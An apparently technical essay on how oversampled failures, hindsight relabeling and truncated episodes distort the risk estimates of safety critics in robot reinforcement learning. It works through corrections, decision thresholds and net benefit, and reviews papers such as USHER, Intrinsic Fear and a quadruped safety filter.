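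The sampling ratio follows from the sizes of the tables. Suppose the default table holds D transitions, the event table holds E of the same transitions, and a share η of each batch comes from the event table. The sampler draws each transition outside the event table at a rate of (1 − η) / D and each one inside it at a rate of (1 − η) / D + η / E. The ratio is

r = 1 + ηD / ((1 − η)E).

A buffer of a million transitions with two falls and a history of 50 steps gives E = 100. If half of each batch comes from the fall table, r is about 10,000.

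In Kompella and colleagues' example, an action has two equally likely endings, one of which counts as an event. If the buffer holds only this action and η is 0.5, the event ending makes up half of the draws from the default table and all of the draws from the event table, or 75% overall. The exact weights are therefore 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 for the event ending and 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 for the other.

Their own correction gives a transition outside the event tables a weight of 1 / (1 − η), which is also 2. A transition inside gets 1 − ηu, where u is the share of that action's outcomes that stay outside the tables. Here that weight is 0.75, slightly more than the exact weight, and the event ends up with a probability of 53%. The error is much larger for rare events, and an event with a true probability of 0.1% ends up at about 20%. An engineer who wants a calibrated failure probability should therefore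 use the exact weights.

The correction needs counts for every state and action, which are available only in small, discrete problems. For continuous problems, Kompella and colleagues outline an approximation based on the priority structure of prioritized replay, but they warn that it may slow learning. In their mildly random tests, they used longer histories instead of weights.

A longer history helps because it includes more outcomes that were not failures. Suppose a robot falls in one stumble out of ten and keeps walking until it falls. A table that holds only the last stumble of each walk contains only falls. A table that holds every stumble contains nine recoveries per fall on average, which gives the true rate of 10%.

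This breaks down when an episode can also end safely, such as when a crossing ends at the far wall, because a safe ending never enters the fall table. But if the history covers the whole crossing, every step of a failing crossing has the same sampling ratio. The engineer is then oversampling whole episodes, and dividing the odds by r restores the true risk for an undiscounted safety critic that evaluates the current policy.

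### Hindsight replay and the missing accidents

Hindsight experience replay, which relabels a missed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the robot ended up, makes danger look rarer than it is. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) give a simple example by adding an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. In a world of 100 places, this action reaches any given goal 1% of the time. After relabeling, the landing place becomes the goal, so the jump seems to succeed every time and the agent learns to always jump.

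Bayes' rule gives the size of the bias. Let m(s, a) be the probability that hindsight will later pick a certain goal g when the robot takes action a in state s, and let m(s′) be the same probability once the robot has reached the next state s′. Among the transitions that hindsight labels with g, the next state is s′ with probability

P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′) / m(s, a).

The formula relies on the Markov property. Schramm and colleagues also let m depend on the number of steps left in the episode, because hindsight goals come from those steps.

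Suppose the robot is on the path that stops it 75% of the time, and the goal lies beyond that path. Suppose also that hindsight picks this goal in 20% of the cases where the robot gets through, and never when it gets stuck. Then m(s, a) is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the ratio is 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 for getting through and 0 for getting stuck. In the training data, the robot therefore gets through with probability 0.25 × 4 = 1.

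Inverting the ratio would give a weight of 1/4 for getting through. No weight can restore the cases in which the robot got stuck, because the data for this goal contain none. Schramm and colleagues' method, USHER, therefore draws a share α of the training goals at random from all possible goals, regardless of what happened to the robot, and uses the weight

W = m(s, a) / [α m(s, a) + (1 − α) m(s′)].

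With α = 0.5, the robot gets through in 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 62.5% of the mixed data and gets stuck in 37.5%. Multiplying these frequencies by their weights, 0.4 and 2, gives the true probabilities, 25% and 75%.

The engineer doesn't know m in advance, so a second output of the critic network learns it by bootstrapping. The weights can also be large. The weight for getting stuck is 100 when α = 0.01, one of the values Schramm and colleagues use. They cap the weights, which lowers the variance but brings back some of the bias.

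Bias-Corrected HER, an earlier method from 2021, also tried to compute importance weights for hindsight goals. Schramm and colleagues argue that its derivation is wrong because it assumes that the next state is independent of the goal once the state and action are known. This is true of a goal that the engineer sets before the episode, but a hindsight goal comes from what happens afterwards, so it carries information about the next state. In the example, knowing that the goal lies beyond the risky area raises the probability of getting through from 25% to 100%.

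USHER behaved more cautiously than hindsight replay in several tests. A simulated car trained with hindsight replay learned to run a red light, while the USHER car waited for the light to change. In a ball-throwing task with a 50% chance of wind, USHER hit the target in 75% of attempts and hindsight replay in 55%. USHER underestimated its reward in this task, probably because the wind stayed the same for the whole episode and the robot couldn't observe it, which violated the Markov property.

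Schramm and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot in simulation to get around obstacles, one of which sometimes blocked the shortest route. When it did, the robot trained with hindsight replay kept driving into it, while the one trained with USHER hit it once and turned around. In simulation, USHER succeeded nearly every time and hindsight replay about half the time. On the physical robot, which replayed action sequences recorded in simulation, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and hindsight replay reached 4. A two-goal difference could easily be chance, so the simulated results are better evidence.

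Blier and Ollivier prove that hindsight replay is unbiased if an action in a given state always has the same result and every goal is reachable from every starting state. This helps explain its success in robot simulators, which often contain no randomness. On three robot-arm tasks without randomness, USHER did about as well as hindsight replay.

Blier and Ollivier also propose an unbiased method that computes the average effect of reaching a goal algebraically, without relabeling, so the agent doesn't have to wait until it reaches a goal by chance. They report a higher variance than with hindsight replay. Schramm and colleagues found the same when they tested the method on the task with the freezing jump, where USHER learned a successful policy.

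### Failures that cut an episode short

In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found a related bias in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a network to distinguish states that a robot later reached from randomly chosen ones. The network's score ranks actions by how likely they are to lead to a goal. The method picks a later state h steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1), so nearer states are more likely.

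If the robot falls, there are no later states to pick, so the standard method picks only from the L states before the fall and scales their probabilities up to add to 1. Before scaling, they add to 1 − γ^L, which Li and colleagues call the survival mass. With γ = 0.99, the survival mass is 0.096 for a robot that falls after ten more steps and 0.993 for one that stays up for 500. Scaling therefore makes the first robot's states count about ten times as much as they should. As a result, an action that reaches the goal and then topples the robot can look as good as one that reaches the goal and stays there.

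Their August 2026 paper adds two corrections. The first multiplies the loss on each training example by its survival mass, which keeps short episodes from counting too much. The score still describes only where the robot goes if it survives, so two actions that lead to the same places get the same score even if one has a survival mass of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The second trains a small network to estimate each action's survival mass Z, and adds log Z to the action's score. In this example, that raises the safer action's score above the other's by log 9, or about 2.2.

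The quantity 1 − Z is a discounted failure probability, much like the output of the safety critic in *Recovery RL*. The network learns it by classifying whether the robot was still running after a randomly drawn number of steps. So if an engineer oversampled failures to train the network, its estimated failure probability would be inflated again.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated navigation and walking tasks, with five random seeds each. They lowered the floor friction in the walking tasks to make falls more likely. Robots trained with their method spent at least as much time at the goal as robots trained with the standard method on every task, and clearly more on nine. These results show better behaviour but do not measure whether Z matches observed survival.

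### What the corrections cost

The methods differ most in what the engineer has to know beforehand.

| Correction | What the engineer must know | Extra computation | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for simulated accidents (Frank and colleagues, *FIRE*) | The true accident rate, and how to change it in the simulator | Very little | A wrong rate, which biases every step |
| Weights for event tables | How often each action's outcomes enter a table | Counts for every state and action | A very large r, which gives most failures almost no weight |
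| USHER | Nothing in advance | About 2.5 times as many network evaluations per batch as hindsight replay | Errors in the learned goal probabilities, and hidden causes such as wind |
| Survival mass (Li and colleagues) | Which episodes ended in failure | One small extra network | Episodes cut off by a time limit, which count as survived |

The extra computation was not a problem for Schramm and colleagues, because simulation took up most of the training time. It could matter more for a robot with a fast simulator and a large network.

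### When TD learning manages without extra failures

Bootstrapping can also estimate a rare probability accurately from data in which every outcome occurs at its natural rate. In the three-step chain, counting falls directly takes about 100,000 caught feet, or 111,000 transitions, to estimate the risk of 0.001 to within 10% (one standard error). A critic with a table of values can estimate each of the three probabilities of 0.1 separately and multiply them, which takes about 8,100 transitions for the same precision if the data are spread evenly over the three states. For a chain of ten such steps, counting takes about a trillion transitions and the table about 90,000.

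Cheng and Weare (2024) prove a general version of this result in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*. They study least-squares TD, which estimates the transition probabilities from data and solves for all the values at once. In the problems they consider, the data needed for a given relative accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of states n if the engineer counts outcomes, but grows no faster than n³ with least-squares TD.

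The proof requires that every state have a reasonable share of the data, that common transitions connect the states, and that long jumps be very unlikely, so the rare event has to happen through a series of fairly ordinary steps. Cheng and Weare tested the result on a line of n = 20, 40 or 80 states with three regions that are hard to leave. One task was to estimate the probability of reaching the far end before the near one. When the starting states were spread evenly, the relative error grew more slowly than n³. When they were sampled at their natural frequencies, it grew exponentially, and at 80 states the method usually failed to produce an estimate.

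The robot's chain has the same weakness. At natural frequencies, only one caught foot in 100 leads to a buckled knee, so the last probability is estimated from very few examples. The critic then needs about 111,000 transitions, as many as counting does. Replaying the few recorded buckled knees more often wouldn't help. The engineer has to collect more of them, for instance by starting simulated runs from a tilt or a buckled knee and letting each run end naturally. Like other oversampling of states, this needs no correction when the values are stored in a table.

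The theorem does not cover most safety critics, which are neural networks updated on small batches. Cheng and Weare warn that ordinary TD learning, which adjusts the estimates a little at a time, converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to happen.

Bootstrapping also doesn't reduce the data needed to learn the rate of a sudden accident, such as a motor that seizes without warning in two steps out of a million, because there are no intermediate states to learn from. Measuring that rate to within 10% takes about 50 million steps. If the engineer already knows the rate from tests of the motor, it is better to make the motor seize far more often in the simulator, learn how often the robot then falls, and weight the updates to correct for the higher rate.

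## How inflated risk estimates change decisions

The harm from an inflated risk estimate depends on the kind of decision being made. A robot that uses the estimate to pick the safest of several footholds will walk as well as it would with an accurate estimate, but one that weighs the estimate against a reward may not walk at all.

### Inflated odds work like a higher cost

Suppose an action gains G if it succeeds and loses C if it fails, and its true probability of failure is p. Its expected value is (1 − p)G − pC. Oversampling replaces p with q = rp / (1 + (r − 1)p), so the agent computes

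(1 − q)G − qC = [(1 − p)G − p(rC)] / (1 + (r − 1)p).

The numerator is the value of the action for an agent that knows the true risk but loses rC in a failure. The denominator is always positive, so the fraction has the same sign as the numerator. When the alternative is to do nothing, which has a value of zero, multiplying the odds of failure by r therefore leads to the same choice as multiplying the loss from failure by r.

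Suppose a robot gains 1 for a successful crossing and loses 1,000 for a fall, and the true fall risk is 0.0002. The crossing is worth 0.9998 − 0.2 = 0.80, so the robot should go. If the engineer oversampled falls by r = 20, the critic's risk estimate is 0.0040 and the estimated value is 0.996 − 3.985 = −2.99, so the robot stays where it is. The true risk with a loss of 20,000 per fall would give almost the same value, 0.9998 − 4 = −3.00. The robot should cross whenever the true risk is below 1 in 1,001, but with the inflated estimates it crosses only when the true risk is below 1 in 20,001.

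Many classifiers flag an example when its estimated probability of failure exceeds 50%, which is the wrong threshold if a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. Elkan proved that if the right threshold is p*, the engineer can keep the 50% rule and multiply the number of uneventful training examples by p* / (1 − p*). For the robot, p* is 1/1,001, so the engineer keeps one uneventful crossing in 1,000 and cancels every crossing that scores above 50%.

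Those cancellations are correct, but the oversampled training data already account for the cost of a fall. Charging 1,000 for a fall on top of these estimates counts that cost twice, so the robot behaves as if a fall cost a million. To avoid this, Elkan recommends training on the data as given and applying the costs explicitly to the resulting probabilities.

The equivalence is exact only when the risk is the same whichever option the agent picks, or when the alternative is worth zero. If two actions have different risks, their denominators differ, and the agent can choose the riskier one when it shouldn't. Suppose a robot can take a slow route with a 10% risk of falling or a fast one with a 50% risk. A fall is worth −100, and the fast route saves time worth 1 whether or not the robot falls. The slow route is then worth −10 and the fast one −49. A critic trained on the balanced data, with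 r = 999, estimates the risks at 99.1% and 99.9%. The values become −99.1 and −98.9, so the robot takes the fast route. Oversampling therefore makes an agent too cautious about small risks, and it also makes large risks look nearly equal.

Bootstrapping can also make the added penalty depend on how close the robot is to falling. In the chain from caught foot to tilt to buckled knee, oversampling each dangerous outcome by r = 5 multiplied the odds of a fall by 5 at the buckled knee and by 48 at the caught foot. The robot will therefore be most over-cautious when it is furthest from falling. Hindsight replay instead makes accidents look rarer, which lowers their expected penalty.

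### Which decisions are most sensitive

The table shows what a constant sampling ratio of 20 does to different kinds of decision.

| How the agent uses the estimate | With accurate risks | With r = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the lowest risk | Safest action | Same action |
| Switches to a backup policy at an estimated risk of 10% | Switches at 10% | Switches at a true risk of 0.55% |
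| Multiplies each option's probability by its chance of being safe (two equally likely options, one with a 10% risk) | Picks the risky one 47% of the time | Picks it 24% of the time |
| Weighs a gain of 1 against a loss of 1,000 | Accepts risks up to 0.1% | Accepts risks up to 0.005% |
| Keeps the estimated failure rate below 0.1% | True rate below 0.1% | True rate below 0.005% |
| Adjusts a penalty until the measured failure rate is 0.1% | Penalty of, say, 1,000 per failure | Penalty settles near 50 |

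Oversampling doesn't change a ranking by risk alone if the sampling ratio is the same for every action, because the shift preserves the order of the estimates. If an engineer oversampled falls from one gait but not another, the first gait would look riskier even if both were equally safe.

Inflation affects decisions made with a fixed threshold unless the engineer chose the threshold by watching outcomes. An engineer who found by trial that switching at 70% prevents most falls has already allowed for the inflation. But that threshold is right only for the mix of data that trained the critic. It becomes too strict if failures become rarer in new experience but keep the same share of the training batches. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) show how much behaviour can depend on such a threshold. They gave a simulated agent an internal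 penalty for situations that resemble dangerous examples. Changing the threshold at which the penalty becomes active produced a range of avoidance behaviours, which they compare to anxiety disorders.

The third row follows a rule from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026). An option is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The method learns each option's probability of finishing safely, multiplies it by the policy's probability of choosing that option, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In a simulated city where the risk came mainly from pedestrians and a forbidden zone, a version with a pretrained safety critic had 99% fewer violations on one map than a standard method that penalizes violations.

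The rule suits dangers that are close to certain, but it does little about rare ones. If the risky option has a true risk of 1%, accurate estimates reduce its share of choices only from 50% to 49.7%. Estimates inflated by oversampling with r = 999 reduce it to 8%. An engineer who tried the rule on a rare failure might conclude that oversampling had made it work, when the underlying problem is that the rule gives failures no extra penalty.

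The last two rows describe constrained training, in which the agent maximizes reward subject to a limit on failures. The usual method is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty per unit of risk that the algorithm raises when failures exceed the limit and lowers when they fall below it. If the algorithm compares the limit with the critic's estimates, it enforces a limit about 20 times too strict. If it counts real failures, it lowers the penalty, because the agent is safer than required, until the failure rate matches the limit.

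This self-correction is only partial. For a risk of 0.02%, multiplying the inflated estimate by a penalty of 50 gives an expected penalty of 0.199, almost exactly the correct 0.2. For an action that raises the risk from 10% to 50%, the inflated estimate rises from 69% to 95%, so the expected penalty increases by 13 when it should increase by 400. Measuring failures removes the excess caution about small risks, but it leaves the agent with far too little reason to avoid large ones. The measured failure rate may not reveal this problem if the robot rarely gets into states with large risks.

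### When a risk estimate is worse than none

Medical statisticians have measured the cost of wrong probabilities with *net benefit*, which counts correct alarms and subtracts false ones at an exchange rate set by the decision threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t).

A doctor who treats patients once their risk reaches 20% implicitly accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correct alarm. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so using a model with a negative net benefit is worse than treating nobody.

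Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, simulated 500,000 patients per scenario, with event rates of 1%, 20% and 70%, and added constants to the logits of a perfectly calibrated model. Oversampling events by a factor of r adds log r to the logit, so their shifts of 0.5, 1 and 2 towards higher risk correspond to sampling ratios of about 1.6, 2.7 and 7.4. Miscalibration always reduced net benefit. Models that overestimated risk could be worse than treating nobody, but only at thresholds above the event rate. The loss was smaller when the model ranked patients well and when the threshold was close to the event rate.

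A British version of the Framingham score, which predicts the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, overestimated the risk in a large group of patients. In that group, 6.6% of the women and 8.7% of the men developed cardiovascular disease. At treatment thresholds of about 20% and higher, using the score to choose whom to treat was worse than treating nobody.

For a robot that falls in 0.1% of its crossings, almost any sensible threshold for intervening is above the event rate, so overestimation puts it in the range where a model can do harm. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, gives a simple test for this. Net benefit is positive exactly when the event rate among the flagged cases is higher than the threshold. In symbols, if s is the share of cases flagged and y is the event rate among them,

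net benefit = s(y − t) / (1 − t).

Suppose that out of 100,000 crossings, 200 have a 30% risk of a fall, 5,000 have a 0.8% risk and the rest have none, so 100 end in a fall. The engineer stops the robot when the predicted risk is at least 10%, a threshold that treats nine needless stops as being as bad as one fall. An accurate predictor flags the 200 dangerous crossings, of which 60 would end in a fall. Its net benefit, measured in falls caught, is 60 − 140/9, or about 44 per 100,000 crossings. With r = 20, the 0.8% risks become 13.9%, so the predictor flags all 5,200 crossings that have any risk. It catches all 100 falls, but its net benefit is 100 − 5,100/9, or about −467. Only 1.9% of the flagged crossings would have ended in a fall, far below the 10% threshold. The two predictors rank the crossings identically, so they have the same AUC.

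Hoessly adds that overestimation makes a negative net benefit more likely but does not guarantee one. If no crossing had a risk between 0.55% and 10%, the inflated predictor would flag the same crossings as the accurate one. Hoessly also notes that the net benefit figure is uncertain when a model flags few cases.

In a study of children with Kawasaki disease, which can damage the arteries of the heart, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026, *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*) developed a model meant for doctors. They used oversampling to raise the share of affected children in the training data from 2.4% to 49%. On natural data, the model predicted about 18 times as many cases as were observed (an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.054). Refitting the intercept brought this ratio to 1.00 and reduced the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022. The corrected model had a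 higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one at thresholds from 1% to 28%.

The ratio of 1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted the new intercept on the same validation data they used to measure the ratio, which makes the totals match automatically. Only 16 of the 699 children in those data had the complication, so even a model that predicted zero for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.023. The original error was clearly large, though, with an average prediction of about 42% for a complication that affected 2.3% of the children. An error of that size would have made most treatment thresholds useless.

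### Intrinsic Fear

Lipton and colleagues built inflated estimates into learning itself. Their fear model F, which trains on half danger states (those that preceded a catastrophe) and half safe ones, looks ahead a fixed number of steps, called the fear radius. The agent subtracts the model's output from every Q-learning target:

target = reward + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. The *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty, and the catastrophe itself costs λ.

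If danger states make up 1% of the agent's experience, balancing the batches gives r = 99. A state that precedes a catastrophe 1% of the time then scores 0.5, so the penalty for entering it is 0.5λ instead of 0.01λ. Suppose λ is 1, one corridor gives a reward of 0.8 per step with this 1% risk, and another gives 0.4 with no risk. With an accurate risk estimate, the first corridor is worth 0.79 per step and the agent takes it. With the inflated estimate, it is worth 0.3, so the agent takes the second corridor and gets half the reward.

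The penalty can also grow while the danger stays the same. If the agent improves until danger states make up only 0.1% of the experience in the buffers, r becomes 999 and the same state scores 0.91.

Even an accurate fear model would penalize each catastrophe more than once. With a fear radius of 5, each catastrophe contributes to the scores of about five earlier states, so the expected penalties before it add up to about 5λ, and the catastrophe itself adds another λ. If an engineer sets λ to the total penalty a catastrophe should carry, the actual total is about six times too large, even without oversampling.

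Lipton and colleagues prove two theorems about how much reward the agent gives up. The first assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε. Under these assumptions, the policy learned with fear earns an average reward within λε of the best possible. This is because the best policy would lose at most λε to fear penalties, and the policy that is best under those penalties must earn at least as much after penalties. Removing the penalties can only raise its reward.

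The argument requires the fear score to be zero outside the danger zone. It still works for an inflated score if ε is redefined as the average score the best policy collects, but this weakens the guarantee. For a best policy that spends all its time in states with a 1% risk, the possible loss rises from 0.01λ to 0.5λ, where λ is the fear factor. In one experiment λ is 40, so the theorem is useful only if the best policy spends less than 2.5% of its time in the danger zone. The theorem covers only reward and doesn't guarantee fewer catastrophes.

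The second theorem bounds the reward lost when the fear model is learned from N examples, and the bound shrinks as N grows. The theorem also allows the agent to plan with a smaller discount factor, which reduces the effect of errors in the fear model but makes the agent more short-sighted. The proof treats fear as a yes-or-no classification and assumes that the examples come from the states the agent visits. An appendix adds a term for how those states change between successive policies, but not for the half-and-half batches. With these batches, more data brings the fear model closer to the inflated probability, so a state with a 1% risk keeps a score of 0.5 however large N becomes. The theorem therefore fits a world where each state is either always or never dangerous, and oversampling causes no inflation there.

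The experiments still went well despite the inflated risk estimates. In Adventure Seeker, a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it walks off the edge. An ordinary deep agent kept dying, while every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Inflation probably did little harm because the danger zone is narrow. The player moves about 0.01 per turn on a hill of length 1, so even a very fearful agent only needs to stay about a tenth of the hill away from the edge, which loses it about 10% of its reward. Replaying catastrophes more often, without a fear model, did not improve on the ordinary agent.

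In the Atari experiments, agents with fear scored higher in all three games Lipton and colleagues tried, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as the ordinary agent. Inflated fear therefore doesn't guarantee cautious behaviour. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to trade lives for points.

In the pole-balancing runs where the agent survived longest, the fear model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5 well before a fall. In the bad runs, the score rose above zero only in the last five moves, too late to recover. If r was 99, scores of 0.1 to 0.5 correspond to true risks of about 0.1% to 1%. Oversampling may have helped by making small risks large enough to affect learning. Dividing the odds by r and choosing a larger λ would have the same effect on small risks, and the engineer would know the actual penalty for a catastrophe.

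### A safety filter for a four-legged robot

Ju and colleagues, whose October 2026 safety critic monitors a simulated four-legged robot, keep safe and unsafe samples in separate buffers and draw a fixed share from each, for two reasons. Unsafe events become rarer as the policy improves, so a single buffer would fill up with safe samples. The critic would then fit the current stage of training and forget earlier failures. Both reasons are sound, but they don't support the claim about calibration, because keeping the share of failures in each batch fixed means oversampling them by a growing factor as they become rarer.

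The consequences depend on how the robot uses the critic. Its output h is the logit of the probability of staying safe over the next stretch of steps. At every step, a filter checks whether the policy's action would satisfy

h(next) ≥ 0.5 × h(now) + 0.5 × margin,

with a margin of 0.5. If not, it changes the action by the smallest amount needed, with some slack where the critics in the ensemble disagree. The safety value can then fall towards the margin but, apart from the slack, not below it.

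Oversampling unsafe states subtracts log r from h. Substituting h − log r into both sides of the condition and rearranging gives the same condition with a margin of 0.5 + log r, so oversampling is equivalent to raising the margin, at least if the sampling ratio is the only distortion. The discounted labels and the extra terms in the loss also affect h, so the actual shift isn't exactly log r.

The table gives the margin and the risk of a fall that it allows, assuming batches with 80% unsafe samples.

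| Unsafe share of natural experience | r | Effective margin | Risk at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no oversampling) | 1 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 5% | 76 | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 3,996 | 8.8 | 0.015% |

A margin of 0.5 alone would let the risk of a fall within the next half-second rise to 38%, which no engineer would choose. The margin is reasonable only because oversampling adds to it. The amount added depends on how often the robot fell during training, so the filter becomes about 50 times stricter between the second and third rows with no change in settings. As the robot learns to fall less often, the filter allows less and less risk.

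The filter adds two explicit safeguards by averaging the more pessimistic critics in the ensemble and penalizing slack heavily. Combined with the margin and the oversampling, these make it hard to tell how cautious the robot is meant to be, or which safeguard to relax if it is too cautious.

Ju and colleagues compare their critic with the *SafeFall* predictor on rough and flat ground. In their tables, a false positive is an unsafe episode that the critic predicts is safe, the reverse of the usual convention. On flat ground, the critic missed 8.0% of failures, compared with 16.8% for *SafeFall*, and raised false alarms in 7.4% of safe episodes, compared with 1.6%. Inflated risks would be expected to cause more alarms and fewer misses, but so would the pessimistic averaging, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The reported accuracy of 62% is also hard to reconcile with error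 rates of 8.0% and 7.4%, which should leave an accuracy of at least 85%.

In tests by Ju and colleagues, when the horizon was 50 steps, twice the best length, the filter intervened more often and the robot earned less reward. In some conditions, the robot also succeeded less often. They attribute this to critics that overfit and overestimate risk in unfamiliar conditions. Oversampling is not an obvious cause, because a longer horizon makes more states count as unsafe and so lowers the sampling ratio. But the result shows that a filter that is too strict can make a robot less safe. Another version of their critic relied on a simplified model of the robot's motion. On rough ground, it predicted a sharp drop in safety that did not happen, and the filter corrected actions unnecessarily.

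*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) argues that many safety critics learn a score with no fixed relation to the probability of failure, and that constrained methods built on poorly calibrated critics often become overly conservative. It proposes a critic based on how quickly the probability of staying safe decays over time. In simulated control tasks, this method did about as well as existing ones in both reward and safety, so it remains unclear how much of the over-caution comes from poor calibration and how much from other parts of the design.

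Calibration seems achievable even for difficult inputs. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, used camera images to predict whether a small racing car would stay on the track. They found it easier to give a calibrated probability of staying safe over a long horizon than a correct yes-or-no answer. Their errors came from changes in the images rather than from oversampling, so they used a different correction, but the comparison supports having a safety critic output a probability and checking it.

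### The same distortions in human choices

Psychologists described distortions of this kind in people long before anyone built a replay buffer. When people choose between gambles, they tend to act as if small probabilities were larger than stated and large ones smaller. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose under risk. It uses a *probability weighting function* w(p), which gives the weight that a person attaches to an outcome with probability p. One standard version is a straight line in the log odds:

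logit(w) = k × logit(p) + d.

The shift d raises or lowers all the weights, and the slope k spreads them out or squeezes them together. Oversampling failures at a fixed ratio gives k = 1 and d = log r. Prioritized replay gives d = 0 and k = 1 / (1 + α(1 − β)), which is 0.74 for α = 0.6 and β = 0.4. Using prioritized replay on data with oversampled failures causes both distortions. The table applies to a critic one step from the outcome.

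| Training method | Slope k | Shift d | Estimate when the true risk is 0.1% | Estimate when it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sampling | 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 90% |
| Failures oversampled, r = 20 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.0% | 99.4% |
| Prioritized replay | 0.74 | 0 | 0.62% | 83% |
| Both | 0.74 | 2.2 | 5.3% | 97.9% |

Experiments on people usually find a slope below 1, so prioritized replay resembles human behaviour more closely than plain oversampling does. Platt scaling, which also fits a straight line to the logits, inverts this weighting function. For the last row of the table, it would multiply the critic's logit by 1.36 and subtract 3.0.

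Behaviour alone can't show whether a risk estimate is inflated. A person who turns down a good bet may be exaggerating the chance of losing or may hate losses, and by the cost equivalence, both lead to the same refusals. Likewise, an engineer who sees a robot refuse to cross the hall can't tell whether its critic overestimates the chance of a fall or its penalty for falling is too high. To find out, the engineer can compare the critic's estimates with the observed rate of falls.

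The analogy is limited because the people in these experiments usually know the probabilities, and some economists regard the way they weight them when choosing as a legitimate preference. A critic's inflated estimate, however, is a wrong prediction of how often the robot will fall.

### Overestimating on purpose

Some engineers reasonably want their estimates to be too high, because a missed fall can destroy a robot while a false alarm wastes a few seconds. Ju and colleagues defend their extra false alarms this way. If that difference in harm is the only reason, though, an engineer could make the penalty for a fall 20 times larger and leave the estimates alone. The robot would refuse the same crossings, and the number 20 would appear in the settings, where a colleague could question it. An explicit penalty also preserves the difference between a 10% risk and a 50% risk, which oversampling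 almost erases.

A better argument for inflated estimates is that an agent choosing the best of many actions tends to pick those whose risk it has underestimated. If 20 footholds all have a true risk of 1% and the estimates are noisy, the lowest estimate will probably be well below 1%. Raising all the estimates offsets this error on average, but it doesn't change which foothold the agent picks. It also raises the estimates equally in familiar situations, where the critic is accurate, and in strange ones, where it may be badly wrong. An upper confidence limit, or the disagreement within an ensemble, adds more caution where the critic's estimates are less certain.

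Conditions in use may also be more dangerous than those in training. A robot trained in a dry hall will probably fall more often outdoors, so its failure rate in the hall would be too low to use for the correction. An engineer who expects five times as many falls can divide the balanced classifier's odds by about 200 instead of 999, then adjust the divisor using data on real falls. This assumes that falls outdoors look like falls in the hall, but leaving the odds uncorrected relies on the same assumption and also implies a failure rate of 50%.

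The argument from learning speed is stronger. Tiny probabilities may affect an agent too little for it to learn from them, as in the pole-balancing task. In that case, the engineer can train on oversampled failures, correct the critic's output, and multiply the corrected risk by a large penalty during training. A monitoring system can then use the corrected probability while the agent learns from the penalty.

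Leaving the inflated score uncorrected is most defensible when the engineer has no usable estimate of the failure rate. The score still ranks situations by risk, and the engineer can choose a threshold by observing how many falls and needless stops each setting produces. That threshold has to change when the policy or the mix of training data changes, and the engineer should not multiply the score by the cost of a fall.
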